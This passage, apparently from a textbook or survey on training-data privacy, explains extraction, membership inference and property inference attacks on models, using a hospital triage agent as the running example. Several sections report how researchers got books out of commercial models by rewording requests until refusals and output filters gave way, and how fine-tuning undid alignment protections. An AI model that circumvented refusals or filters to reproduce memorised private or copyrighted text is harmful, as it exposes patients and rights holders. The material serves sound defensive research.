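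Suppose the insurer gives the triage agent the first half of a real nurse's note, and the agent assigns a probability of 90% to each correct token in the second half, which is 50 tokens long. The chance *p* that a sample reproduces the second half exactly is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is one exact copy in every 194 samples on average. In 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one copy is 1 − (1 − 0.00515)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.4%. At 99% per token, *p* rises to 61%. At 50% per token, *p* is less than one in a thousand trillion, so a model that predicts text well but hasn't memorized the note will almost never produce a long exact copy.

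Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%. To check that threshold, they ran the test on novels published after the models were trained. In one of these novels, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a *p* of less than a trillionth of the threshold.

A host with the weights can measure *p* without drawing samples, because a single pass through the model gives all 50 probabilities. The host can also search for the most probable continuation, which often produces a nearly exact copy in one attempt even when *p* is only about 0.1%.

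Nurses' notes are more formulaic than novels, which makes the results harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues argue that producing a text does not prove that a model memorised it, since a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. Similarly, any model trained on medical notes might write that a patient "denies chest pain, fever or shortness of breath" without having memorised a particular note. Names, dates and unusual details are much better evidence of memorisation.

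The test also requires the tester to know the true continuation. The insurer may know only a member's name and the date of her visit, and must decide whether the text the agent produces after them is real. If the agent gives every digit in a phone number a probability close to 1, the number was probably in its training data.

### Whole books from open weights

Cooper and colleagues ran this test throughout 200 books on 14 open-weight models, moving forward ten characters at a time. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in the collection on average, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. About 91% of *Harry Potter* lay in passages with *p* of at least 1%, and 43% in passages with *p* of at least 50%. For *Sandman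 Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, the figures were 0.4% and 0.1%, and most of the 200 books were closer to these figures than to those for *Harry Potter*.

Prompted with the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book by continuing from its own output. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The only other input was a chapter heading wherever the model would otherwise have stopped.

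A longer prefix can reveal much more of the training text. The test recovered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with a 50-token prefix and nearly 80% with an 800-token prefix. An insurer that already holds part of a patient's file has a similar advantage, because it can use that part as the prefix.

Model size only partly explains how much of a book a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models also generally memorised more of a given book than older ones of the same size.

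Most agents use models trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. This training, often called *alignment*, makes extraction harder. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that its best attack on aligned open-weight models recovered exact 50-token passages at rates of 2.8% to 6.0%. Allowing up to ten wrong tokens raised the rate to as much as 18.8% on Llama 3 70B.

However, the text is still in the weights. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B by measuring the share of a book's words that each reproduced in runs of at least five words. The original model reached 92%, while the aligned version reproduced only 10.5% to 24.5%, depending on the book. After they fine-tuned the aligned version on Haruki Murakami's novels, the share rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%, even though the test books were by other authors. Any white-box host can fine-tune its copy of an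 agent in the same way and undo much of the protection that alignment gives.

### Models reached only by queries

A host limited to query access faces the developer's refusals and filters as well. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the text that followed, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after many attempts with altered wording. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

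| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by risk. Most attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, and the method failed entirely on a novel published after the models' training. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but starting again from later chapters could extract more memorised text.

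Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way, and also fine-tuned the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1. They trained each model to expand a plot summary into prose, then gave it summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of a book's words in runs of five or more, and no run exceeded 26 words. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words.

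These percentages pool 100 attempts at every passage and count short runs, so they are less dramatic than they sound. In the tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, the average was 48.5%, and about three-quarters of the words counted were in runs of only five to nine words. But the output repeated long stretches of some books. Runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

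Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels led the models to reproduce other authors' books about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's did, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories led them to reproduce very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restored the models' access to text they had already stored. An originator that fine-tunes another company's model may therefore expose some of that company's training data along with its own.

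Famous novels are easy to extract from a language model because the web holds many copies and quotations of them. A nurse's note that appeared once among trillions of tokens would be much harder to extract. But the hospital's notes are more likely to enter an agent later in training, when the dataset is much smaller.

### Data from the later stages of training

After learning from general text, a model usually goes through *post-training* on chosen questions, example answers and tasks. This data is often an originator's main commercial secret. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered some of it by prompting models with formatting that their developers had introduced only in post-training. The models then produced questions and answers without further prompting. The attack requires control over the formatting, which the host of an open-weight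 model has but the user of a commercial service normally lacks.

Barbero and colleagues generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B, whose developer has published its training data, and compared them with the 939,000 examples from one stage of its post-training. Comparing the texts character by character suggested that the model had memorised almost nothing. Using a second model to score how close the texts were in meaning revealed at least ten times as much memorisation. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed the wrong options in the multiple choice. The similarity between the original and the copy was 0.70 by characters and 0.99 by meaning.

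The meaning score is better at finding useful copies, but two independent questions of a common type can also score highly. As with reconstructed images, only a comparison with similar examples that the model never saw can distinguish copying from coincidence. There is clearer evidence that the samples are useful for training. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of them and compared it with one trained on the real data. The model trained on the samples scored 78% on school mathematics problems, against 74% for the other. It scored 17% against 21% on harder problems, but only 50% against 66% on following precise instructions. A competitor could therefore get much of the benefit of the secret data without any exact copies.

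Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. It reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The probability of the model generating some questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during this training, although the training objective does not directly reward memorising questions. They could not explain the mechanism.

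### Small adapters trained on private data

An originator often leaves a published base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an *adapter*, on its private data. The most common kind, LoRA, trains two much thinner matrices for each chosen weight matrix and adds their product to it. The width of the thin matrices is called the *rank*. The adapter is a small file that the originator can send to anyone who has the base model.

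Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-sequence experiment on adapters and found that they stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight on a small base model. On larger base models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, the simplest adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable weight. A typical adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million trainable weights, so at 2 bits each it could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

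That capacity is large compared with a hospital's notes. If the hospital fine-tuned the triage agent on 100,000 notes of 200 tokens each, the adapter would have room for 4 bits per token, about 2,000 times as much as in the earlier pretraining calculation. At 3 bits per token, the notes would need 60 million bits, so the adapter could hold all of them, although training it to do a task would not necessarily use all that capacity.

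Tan and colleagues tested how much ordinary fine-tuning stores. They planted secret eight-digit numbers, each carrying 26.4 bits of information, among 2,000 training examples and trained an adapter on the full set for three passes.

| Times the secret appeared in the dataset | Bits stored (average) | Approximate chance that the adapter gives the right number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
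| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

The chances in the last column are calculated from the averages, so individual secrets could be much easier or harder to extract. The model stored none of these secrets during reinforcement learning, because it never happened to generate the right number and so was never rewarded for it. This is compatible with the findings of Barbero and colleagues, who recovered training questions rather than the secret answers that Tan and colleagues measured. Reinforcement learning can still make a model store answers that it often produces. On simple addition, a model trained this way stored about a third as much about its particular training examples as a model with the same accuracy trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

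Evidence from extraction attacks is mixed. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning made personal data easier to extract, but *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) found that LoRA adapters resisted extraction even without differential privacy. The planted secrets suggest how an adapter can resist extraction and still hold private information. After a secret had appeared once, the adapter had stored about a sixth of it, which is far too little to output the number but may be enough for a membership test. A failed extraction attack is therefore weak evidence that an adapter is safe to share.

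Rashid and colleagues report much higher rates in *federated learning*, where several parties train a shared model and exchange weights instead of data. A participant who kept copies of the model from intermediate rounds reconstructed up to 63% of other participants' sensitive text, and up to 71% by also altering certain weights during training. The intermediate copies leaked more than the final model because a model partly forgets one participant's data as it trains on the others'. The insurer in the triage example takes no part in training and would normally receive only the finished agent. But if the hospital kept sending it new versions, the insurer would collect a similar series of copies, and a later version would not necessarily make an earlier leak harmless.

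### Similar text in place of the original

A host that cannot extract the original training text may still find a substitute in public text. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for an attacker who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The method searches a large collection of public text for documents whose gradients best match the change in the weights, meaning that training on them would move the weights in a similar direction.

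A model trained on randomly chosen documents sorted news stories by topic with 65% accuracy. Training on documents chosen by the method raised accuracy to 80%, compared with 88% for the real training data. A second test, on web documents, measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. The method reduced perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for a model trained on the real data.

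The method cannot return a private document, because it selects only from text that is already public. For the hospital, the leak is more a commercial problem than a threat to patients, since a rival could train a competing agent on the selected text. Someone might also infer from the selection what the private notes were about. *WARP*, a related method, estimates only the mix of subjects in the training data. In controlled experiments, its estimate of each subject's share was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for the language model BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2.

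### Removing duplicates and personal details

Repetition increases memorisation, so an originator can delete repeated text before training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues tested models on web text from which they had removed every duplicate. On the largest datasets, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so the apparent extraction was due to good prediction. On very small datasets, the models completed every training passage when given the first 32 tokens. Removing duplicates therefore works well when the data far exceeds the model's capacity, as it does in pretraining, but perhaps not for an adapter trained on one hospital's notes. Fine-tuning also commonly makes several passes over the data, so the model sees even a unique note more than once.

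Near-duplicates are also a problem, because a program that deletes only exact duplicates misses them. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages they had extracted. About 90% of the passages over 150 words had no exact copy there, but only 13% had no match when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. Hospital notes can contain many near-duplicates, for example when a doctor copies yesterday's note and changes one line.

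The hospital could also remove names, addresses and other identifying details. This limits what an exact copy reveals, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* warns that attackers can often infer the missing details from context. For example, a note about the mayor's broken hip identifies the patient even without a name.

### Filtering what the model says

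An *output filter* checks a model's text before the user sees it and blocks anything too close to protected material. Google uses one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Liu and colleagues queried that model, it sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice that named the book. Ahmed and colleagues got around much of this filtering by changing ordinary settings and rewording their requests. Filters that compare characters also miss reworded copies, such as the arithmetic question from OLMo 2.

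An untrusted host with white-box access can run the model without the filter. The filter can also leak patients' notes, because it needs each note, or something computed from it, to recognise the text. If the hospital shipped the notes with the agent, it would give the insurer the text the filter was meant to protect. Shipping hashes of the notes instead would be safer, but the insurer could still check guesses against them. Filters are useful mainly when the originator runs them on its own machine, between the model and the user.

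### Keeping records outside the model

The most direct precaution is to leave sensitive records out of training. The originator keeps them in a store on its own machines, and the agent requests a record when it needs one. An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that a model can learn to use records without memorising them. They trained adapters to answer questions about invented personnel files included in the prompt, and the adapters reached 100% accuracy on files that were not used in training. The hospital could likewise use fictional patients' files to teach its agent to read real ones.

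The store protects only the records that the agent does not request. Once a record reaches the insurer's server, it is run-time data that a white-box host can read. The host can also make requests in the agent's name. The hospital can limit and log these requests, and the insurer cannot erase that log by restoring an old snapshot of the agent. The drawbacks are that the agent needs a connection and that the hospital learns which records the agent looks up when the insurer's members use it.

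A store works well for facts that the agent can look up, such as a patient's allergies or current prescriptions, but less well for judgement that the agent should gain from past cases. To recognise an unusual heart attack, the agent has to learn from patients who had one, and sending it a few similar cases each time would show those patients' records to the insurer. The originator therefore has to train on such records and either limit what the weights retain, which is the aim of differential privacy, or prevent the host from reading the weights.

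## Testing for single records and inferring facts about the whole dataset

A host that already holds a person's record may only want to know whether the originator trained on it, and a yes-or-no answer takes much less information than a copy. For example, Tan and colleagues' adapter stored 4.5 bits of a secret number it was trained on once. That typically makes the number about 23 times as probable as a random guess, which a host that already knows the number can check. Facts about the whole dataset can require even less information from any one record, because every record contributes a little to them.

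### Comparing models trained with and without a record

A model usually has a lower error, or *loss*, on its training records than on others. A low loss proves little by itself, since some records are easy, and any competent triage model will recognise a textbook appendicitis. The better question is whether the loss is low for this particular record. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, answers it in four steps:

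1. The attacker gathers records like those in the target's training data, adds the record *z*, and trains many *reference models* on random halves of the collection. It copies the target's design and training settings as closely as it can. About half of the models train on *z*.
2. It measures every reference model's loss on *z*. This gives two distributions, one for models that trained on *z* and one for models that did not.
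3. It measures the target's loss on *z*, called ℓ.
4. It computes the ratio Λ = *p*(ℓ | *z* in the training data) / *p*(ℓ | *z* not in the training data), and answers "yes" if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The insurer trains 128 triage models on its own files, 64 with one customer's visit and 64 without. Their loss on the visit averages 2.0 with it and 3.0 without it, and the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups. The hospital's agent has a loss of 1.6. If both distributions are normal curves,

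Λ = exp([(1.6 − 3.0)² − (1.6 − 2.0)²] / (2 × 0.5²)) = *e*³·⁶ ≈ 37

The observed loss is therefore 37 times as likely if the hospital trained on the visit.

Even with a result like that, the test can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of those tested are in the data. Suppose the insurer tests 100,000 customers, only 100 of them are in the hospital's data, and every record behaves like this one. A cut-off at a loss of 1.6 catches 21 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 255 of the others, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. If the insurer lowers the cut-off to 1.14, it wrongly flags only ten people, but it catches only four of the 100.

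### Measuring success by false positives

The *true-positive rate* is the share of training records that an attack flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other records it flags. Many papers also report the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a random training record gets a higher score than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The invented test has a high AUC of 0.92, but most of the people it flags would not be in the training data.

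For this reason, researchers now prefer to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.01%. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) describes membership inference as asymmetric, because the attacker cares more about a reliable "yes" than a reliable "no". Learning that someone is absent from a hospital's training data reveals almost nothing, since most people are absent from it.

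Real attacks show the same gap between the two measures. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on networks trained to sort photographs into 100 classes. One earlier attack, AdaSIF, had an AUC of 0.92, but at a false-positive rate of 0.01% its true-positive rate was also 0.01%, no better than random guessing.

### Using the weights instead of reference models

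LiRA works best when the attacker knows how the originator trained the target, and it requires a lot of computation. A white-box host can avoid both problems with ImpMIA, an attack from Golbari and colleagues. ImpMIA starts from the margin equation, in which the final weights are a sum of the training records' gradients, each multiplied by a number λᵢ.

The reconstruction attack on this equation has to find the records and the λᵢ together, and merging or splitting records can give it false solutions. In ImpMIA, the attacker supplies a pool of real candidate records and solves only for the λᵢ. This turns the problem into a set of linear equations,

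*A*λ = θ

where each column of *A* is one candidate's gradient. If the gradients are linearly independent, which requires fewer candidates than weights, the equations have at most one exact solution. A large λᵢ is then evidence that the originator trained on record *i*. In practice, Golbari and colleagues solve the equations separately for blocks of about 150,000 weights and average the results, because an outside record is unlikely to get a large λᵢ in block after block.

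They tested the attack on ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 25,000 small images. Such a network has about 11 million weights, far too few to determine all 76.8 million numbers in its training images. Membership inference still worked to some extent. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.01% on CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs. LiRA used 256 reference models.

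| What the attacker does not know | LiRA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant is missing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| The training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Which candidates come from the same source as the training data | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| The share of candidates in the training data | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

An originator that keeps its training settings secret therefore makes LiRA less accurate but does not hinder ImpMIA. The last row probably overstates ImpMIA's performance somewhat. In that test, 50,000 of the 55,000 outside images came from other sources, so an attack could do better by recognising where an image came from instead of whether it was in the training data. Golbari and colleagues also note that the size of the pool affects the measure.

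ImpMIA also tends to miss easy cases, because records far from the margin have a λᵢ near zero. It needs a pool that contains much of the training data, although Golbari and colleagues found it competitive when the pool held only 10% of that data. An insurer that covers a tenth of the hospital's patients might have a sufficient pool, provided that its files contain the same fields as the hospital's records. A claim form without the nurse's note may not match the hospital's record closely enough.

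### Why data seen once is hard to detect

Researchers were long unsure whether membership inference works on large language models, because training even one reference model of that size is so expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 to run LiRA properly. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and the largest training sets held 50 million web documents.

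In the main test, Hayes and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio, and showed it each document once, as is common in pretraining. The attack beat guessing, but its highest AUC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million weights, and it scored only 0.553 on the largest model. It reached 0.753 on a model with 140 million weights after one pass over about 1 million documents, a seventh of the standard amount for that model, but fell back below 0.7 with much smaller training sets. When the training set stayed fixed at 8.3 million documents, larger models were consistently more vulnerable.

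Repeated passes over the training data clearly raised the AUC. For a model with 44 million weights, it was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. For a model with 140 million weights, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. At the lowest false-positive rates, however, later passes sometimes lowered the true-positive rate.

A document seen once affects only one of many thousands of updates, and later updates partly overwrite its effect. Hayes and colleagues found that longer documents and those from late in training were easier to detect. The loss on a document also depends on random factors, such as the order of the training data. For many documents, this variation hides the small drop in loss from having trained on them. Training the same kind of model again with the data in a different order could change the attack's result from "yes"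 to "no".

Some papers reported that attacks without reference models reached an AUC of about 0.8 on commercial-scale models. Many of these papers compared text from before the model's training cut-off with text written after it. Hayes and colleagues explain that an attack can do well on such a test by detecting differences between the older and newer text, whether or not the model has memorized the older text. In controlled tests, attacks without reference models often barely beat guessing.

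An attack can detect that a document was in the training data even when extracting the document is impractical. Of the 1,000 documents that the LiRA attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting one exact copy of even the easiest of those 713.

The hospital's notes are probably more exposed than a web page in pretraining data, since fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset. The host may also have the published model that the hospital started from, which it can use as a reference. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a recent attack that compares the losses of the target and a pretrained model within short windows of text and requires no further training. If a note's rare details have become much more predictable since fine-tuning but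 its stock phrases have not, the hospital probably trained on that note.

### Giving less detailed answers

One defense is to make the agent's outputs coarser. If the agent returns only a label, the host can no longer compute the loss that LiRA needs.

The label alone still reveals something about whether a record was in the training data. In the simplest *label-only* attack, which Golbari and colleagues trace to Yeom and colleagues in 2018, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. Suppose the triage agent is right on all its training records and on 80% of others. On an even mixture of the two, the attacker guesses correctly 60% of the time. But the attacker also wrongly flags 80% of the records that were not in the training data, so a "yes" is weak evidence about any one record.

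Li and Zhang (2021) used a more sensitive signal. They changed the input step by step until the label flipped, then measured the size of the change, which tends to be larger for training records. A host can get a similar measure by making small random changes to a record many times and counting how often the label stays the same. Golbari and colleagues also cite two label-only attacks from 2024 that are designed to need a single query.

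Coarser outputs therefore make membership inference slower and usually weaker, but do not prevent it. They also withhold useful information from honest users, such as a nurse who may want to know that the agent was only 51% sure. They do not protect against a white-box host, which can read the probabilities before the program rounds them, so they are useful only if something else, such as encryption or an enclave, hides the weights and intermediate values.

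An agent that writes text benefits even less, because the host can request thousands of answers and count what appears in them. This is enough for some attacks on whole datasets.

### Inferring a property of the dataset

Property inference also uses comparison models, but to infer a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share *r* of patients with HIV. The insurer assembles datasets with different known shares, perhaps 1%, 5% and 10%, and trains several *shadow models* on each. It then trains another model, the *meta-classifier*, to predict the share from a shadow model's weights or outputs, and applies it to the hospital's agent to estimate *r*.

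Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, measure success by how much the agent improves the attacker's guess:

advantage = E[*d*₀ − |*r* − *r̂*|]

Here *r̂* is the attacker's estimate and *d*₀ is the average error of the best guess without the agent. If every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, that guess is 50%, which is wrong by 25 percentage points on average. An attacker who knows that HIV is rare starts with a much smaller error, so the agent has to reveal more to improve the guess.

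Attackers can also infer properties unrelated to people. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment on models trained to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining on an organisation's computers. The attackers used such a model to work out whether those computers had the processor flaws Meltdown or Spectre. An agent can likewise reveal facts about its training environment.

*SNAP* (2022) describes *property existence*, an attack that falls between membership inference and property inference. The attacker tries to learn whether the data contains any record of a certain kind, such as a patient with a particular rare disease, without knowing anyone's full record. If the data comes from a small town, confirming that such a record exists might identify the patient.

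Hartmann and colleagues describe another intermediate case, *distributional membership inference*. The attacker wants to know whether a certain person contributed data but knows only what that person's records would typically look like, whereas LiRA would require the exact records. For example, someone might estimate a neighbour's weight and blood pressure and test whether a database of cancer patients includes several days of such readings.

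### Three sources of leakage

Hartmann and colleagues trace a model's leaks of such facts to three sources. The hardest to remove is the relationship that the model exists to learn, the expected label for each input, or E[*Y* | *X*]. Their example is a sports shop that predicts who will buy a surfboard. If the predictions rise from June to August, the customers live in the northern hemisphere. In a mining town, a cough more often signals serious lung disease, so a good triage agent trained there will treat coughs as more urgent. A perfect model leaks the most this way, and the originator can't remove the leak without making the agent worse at its job.

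A model can also leak because its built-in assumptions do not match the data. Suppose the true rule is *y* = *x* + 1, but the originator fits a line through the origin, *y* = β*x*. If every *x* in the training data is 1, then every *y* is 2 and the best β is 2. If every *x* is 2, then every *y* is 3 and the best β is 1.5. The rule is the same in both datasets, but β reveals which values of *x* were common. More data of the same kind does not help, because β still converges to the revealing value. A better-chosen model, here one with a constant term, removes the leak and predicts more accurately.

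The remaining source is the limited size of the dataset. Even with the right kind of model, the fitted slope varies by chance, with variance σ²/(*ns*²) for *n* records, where σ is the noise in the labels and *s* is the spread of the inputs. Doubling the spread cuts the variance to a quarter, so a slope far from its expected value suggests that the inputs were close together. This evidence becomes weaker as *n* grows.

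Collecting more data reduces the leak from chance, but it can increase the total leak because it also helps the model learn E[*Y* | *X*] more exactly. Hartmann and colleagues advise originators to deal with the other two sources first. They also suggest training the model to rely only on causes of the label and ignore inputs that are only correlated with it. An agent that judges urgency from symptoms and ignores the patient's postcode reveals less about where the patients live. In the mining town, though, the link between coughs and lung disease is real, and the agent should use that link unless it has a more direct sign, such as the patient's occupation.

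### Language models and the share of female patients

*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* tests property inference on models fine-tuned with 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers set the share of female patients at 30%, 50% or 70% and tried to recover it. One attack uses three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", to make the model generate 2,000 fictional patients per opening, then counts the women among them. The other trains about 40 shadow models to find which words, such as "his" or "ovaries", become more or less frequent as the share changes.

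The researchers trained some models on whole conversations and others only on the doctors' answers. These are the average errors for Llama 3 8B, in percentage points:

| Method | Trained on whole conversations | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Ask the model for the share | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Count the invented patients | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Compare word frequencies with shadow models | 3.9 | 8.8 |

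A model trained on whole conversations imitates the patients in its training data closely enough that an attacker can estimate the share of women among them by generating patients and counting. With 500 generated patients, the error was below two percentage points. Training only on the answers protects the data much better, because the model never learns to write the patients' side. The counting attack then did slightly worse than always guessing 50%, partly because Llama 3 tends to generate women even before fine-tuning. The hospital could therefore train its agent to produce only the urgency and the advice, not the nurse's note.

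The word-frequency attack depends on strong assumptions. It assumes the attacker has similar conversations of its own, in which only the share of women differs, and knows the dataset's size, the training method and the base model. In one test on models trained only on answers, using the wrong base model raised the error from 6.9 to 20.2 points. But a white-box host can often recognise a published base model from its architecture and weights, so needing the right one gives little protection.

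The harm from such a leak is disputed. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk, because it reveals facts about a dataset rather than about any particular person. The exception is data from one person or a few, such as the health readings on a single phone, where a property of the dataset also describes its owner. This seems right about individual privacy, but the originator may also want to protect commercial secrets, such as the hospital's patient mix.

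### Hiding or planting a signal

According to *QuanText* (2026), most existing defences against property inference are for classifiers. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* proposes one for language models, in which the originator trains the fine-tuned model further with rewards or preferences until half of its invented patients are women, whatever the true share. The counting attack's error on openings that this extra training had not covered rose from 4.2 percentage points to 11.7 with one training method and 7.6 with another.

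The disguise was incomplete, because the frequency of the word "her" in the output still had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true share of women. The researchers tested only the two query attacks, but a white-box host can also fine-tune its copy, which undid much of the effect of alignment on memorised books, or compare its weights with those of the base model. A more thorough remedy is to drop records before training until the share matches a public figure. This removes the secret from the data, but it wastes records and works only for properties that the originator thought to hide. Differential privacy is of limited help because it protects single records, not facts about the whole dataset.

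In all these attacks, the host has no influence on training. If it does have influence, the leak can be much worse. In *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021), the attacker supplied 9–10% of the training data, chosen so that the finished model's labels depended on the property in question. Label-only queries then revealed the property with more than 90% accuracy. An insurer could supply such data if the hospital retrained the agent on the insurer's logs.

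Malicious training code can also leak data. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents GradLock, code that writes training samples into a model's weights. An attacker can later read the samples from the weights, even after the originator has compressed the model. Most participants in a small user study did not notice or question the malicious code. An originator therefore has to check the code it trains with, even if it trains in private.

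### Estimating the mix of training data

An originator's data often comes from several sources or covers several subjects, and the proportions of each can be a trade secret. *WARP* estimates these proportions from a fine-tuned model and its published base model. The attacker needs sample texts for each subject, but not the training data. For instance, the insurer might collect notes on heart problems, injuries and sick children to estimate the hospital's mix of cases.

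The method first imitates the training run by mixing the two sets of weights:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_f

Here θ₀ and θ_f are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and α takes 15 values between 0 and 1. At each point, the attacker calculates how far training on each sample text would move the weights towards θ_f, then averages the results by subject. Subjects that made up more of the training data should score higher. The attacker can convert the scores into proportions with a fixed formula, or fine-tune models on known mixtures and train a small network to do the conversion.

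The researchers tested WARP on four collections of short texts with between three and ten subjects each. Its average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. A simpler method, which counts the sample texts whose loss fell most during fine-tuning, had average errors of 6.3 for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2, but it beat WARP's best variant for GPT-2 on two of the four collections.

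The imitation path gave better estimates than real copies of the model saved during training. The researchers suggest that real training is noisier than a straight line between its endpoints. Deleting intermediate copies therefore gives the originator little protection against this attack, although those copies can leak other things. Training for longer did not hide the mixture either. On news stories, the estimation error for GPT-2 was 13.0 points after nine passes over the data and 12.4 after 18.

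Both test models are tiny by current standards, and each was fine-tuned in a single round on 5,000 texts. A modern agent usually goes through several stages of training with different objectives, and a straight line between the first and last weights may approximate that path poorly.

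## What a trained policy reveals about its training environment

Some agents learn by trial and error instead of from a fixed collection of records. Suppose the hospital trains a robot to carry medicines around a simulation of its building, then licenses the robot's software to another company. At each step the robot is in a *state*, such as a position in a corridor, and takes an action. The *transition dynamics* are the rules, often probabilistic, that determine the next state. For example, a step forward moves the robot unless there is a wall, and a lift arrives in time on some fraction of attempts. The robot receives a *reward*, a number that is high when it does what the hospital wants. Training adjusts the robot's *policy*, which selects an action for each state, to collect as much reward as possible. The private data is information about the building, including the position of the drug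 store and the doors in front of it.

*How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the leak with an agent that saw a grid from above and learned to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. When the researchers removed the obstacles, the agent still followed its old route. It had memorised the way through one map instead of learning to navigate by sight, so its turns on the empty grid showed where obstacles had been.

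### Inferring a wall from a detour

Take a building of nine cells with the goal in the middle row on the right. The host asks the policy for its action in every other cell and gets these answers:

| Row | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | right | right | down |
| Middle | up | right | goal |
| Bottom | right | right | up |

If only the goal earns a reward and an earlier reward is worth more, the robot should take the shortest open route. From the middle-left cell, the straight route through the centre takes two steps, but the robot goes up and around in four, so the centre is probably a wall. The policy also returns "right" for the centre cell, but it returns some action for any input, even a position the robot could never have occupied in training, so this does not show that the cell is open.

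Now suppose the bottom-left cell is also a wall. The robot still goes up from the middle-left cell, and no other cell's route passes through the bottom left. Every action that training could have shaped stays the same, so both maps fit the answers.

Even the wall in the centre is uncertain, since the cell could be floor where the wheels slip. If each attempt to enter it succeeds with probability *p*, the straight route takes 1/*p* + 1 steps on average. When *p* is below one third, that is more than the four steps of the detour, so the robot would still go around.

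Pan and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because several sets of dynamics can lead to the same policy. More detailed answers from the agent narrow the possible dynamics. If the bottom-left cell is open, going up and going down are equally good from the middle-left cell. An agent that returns probabilities might give each about 50%, while one that returns a single action would not show the tie.

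### Searching for the floor plan

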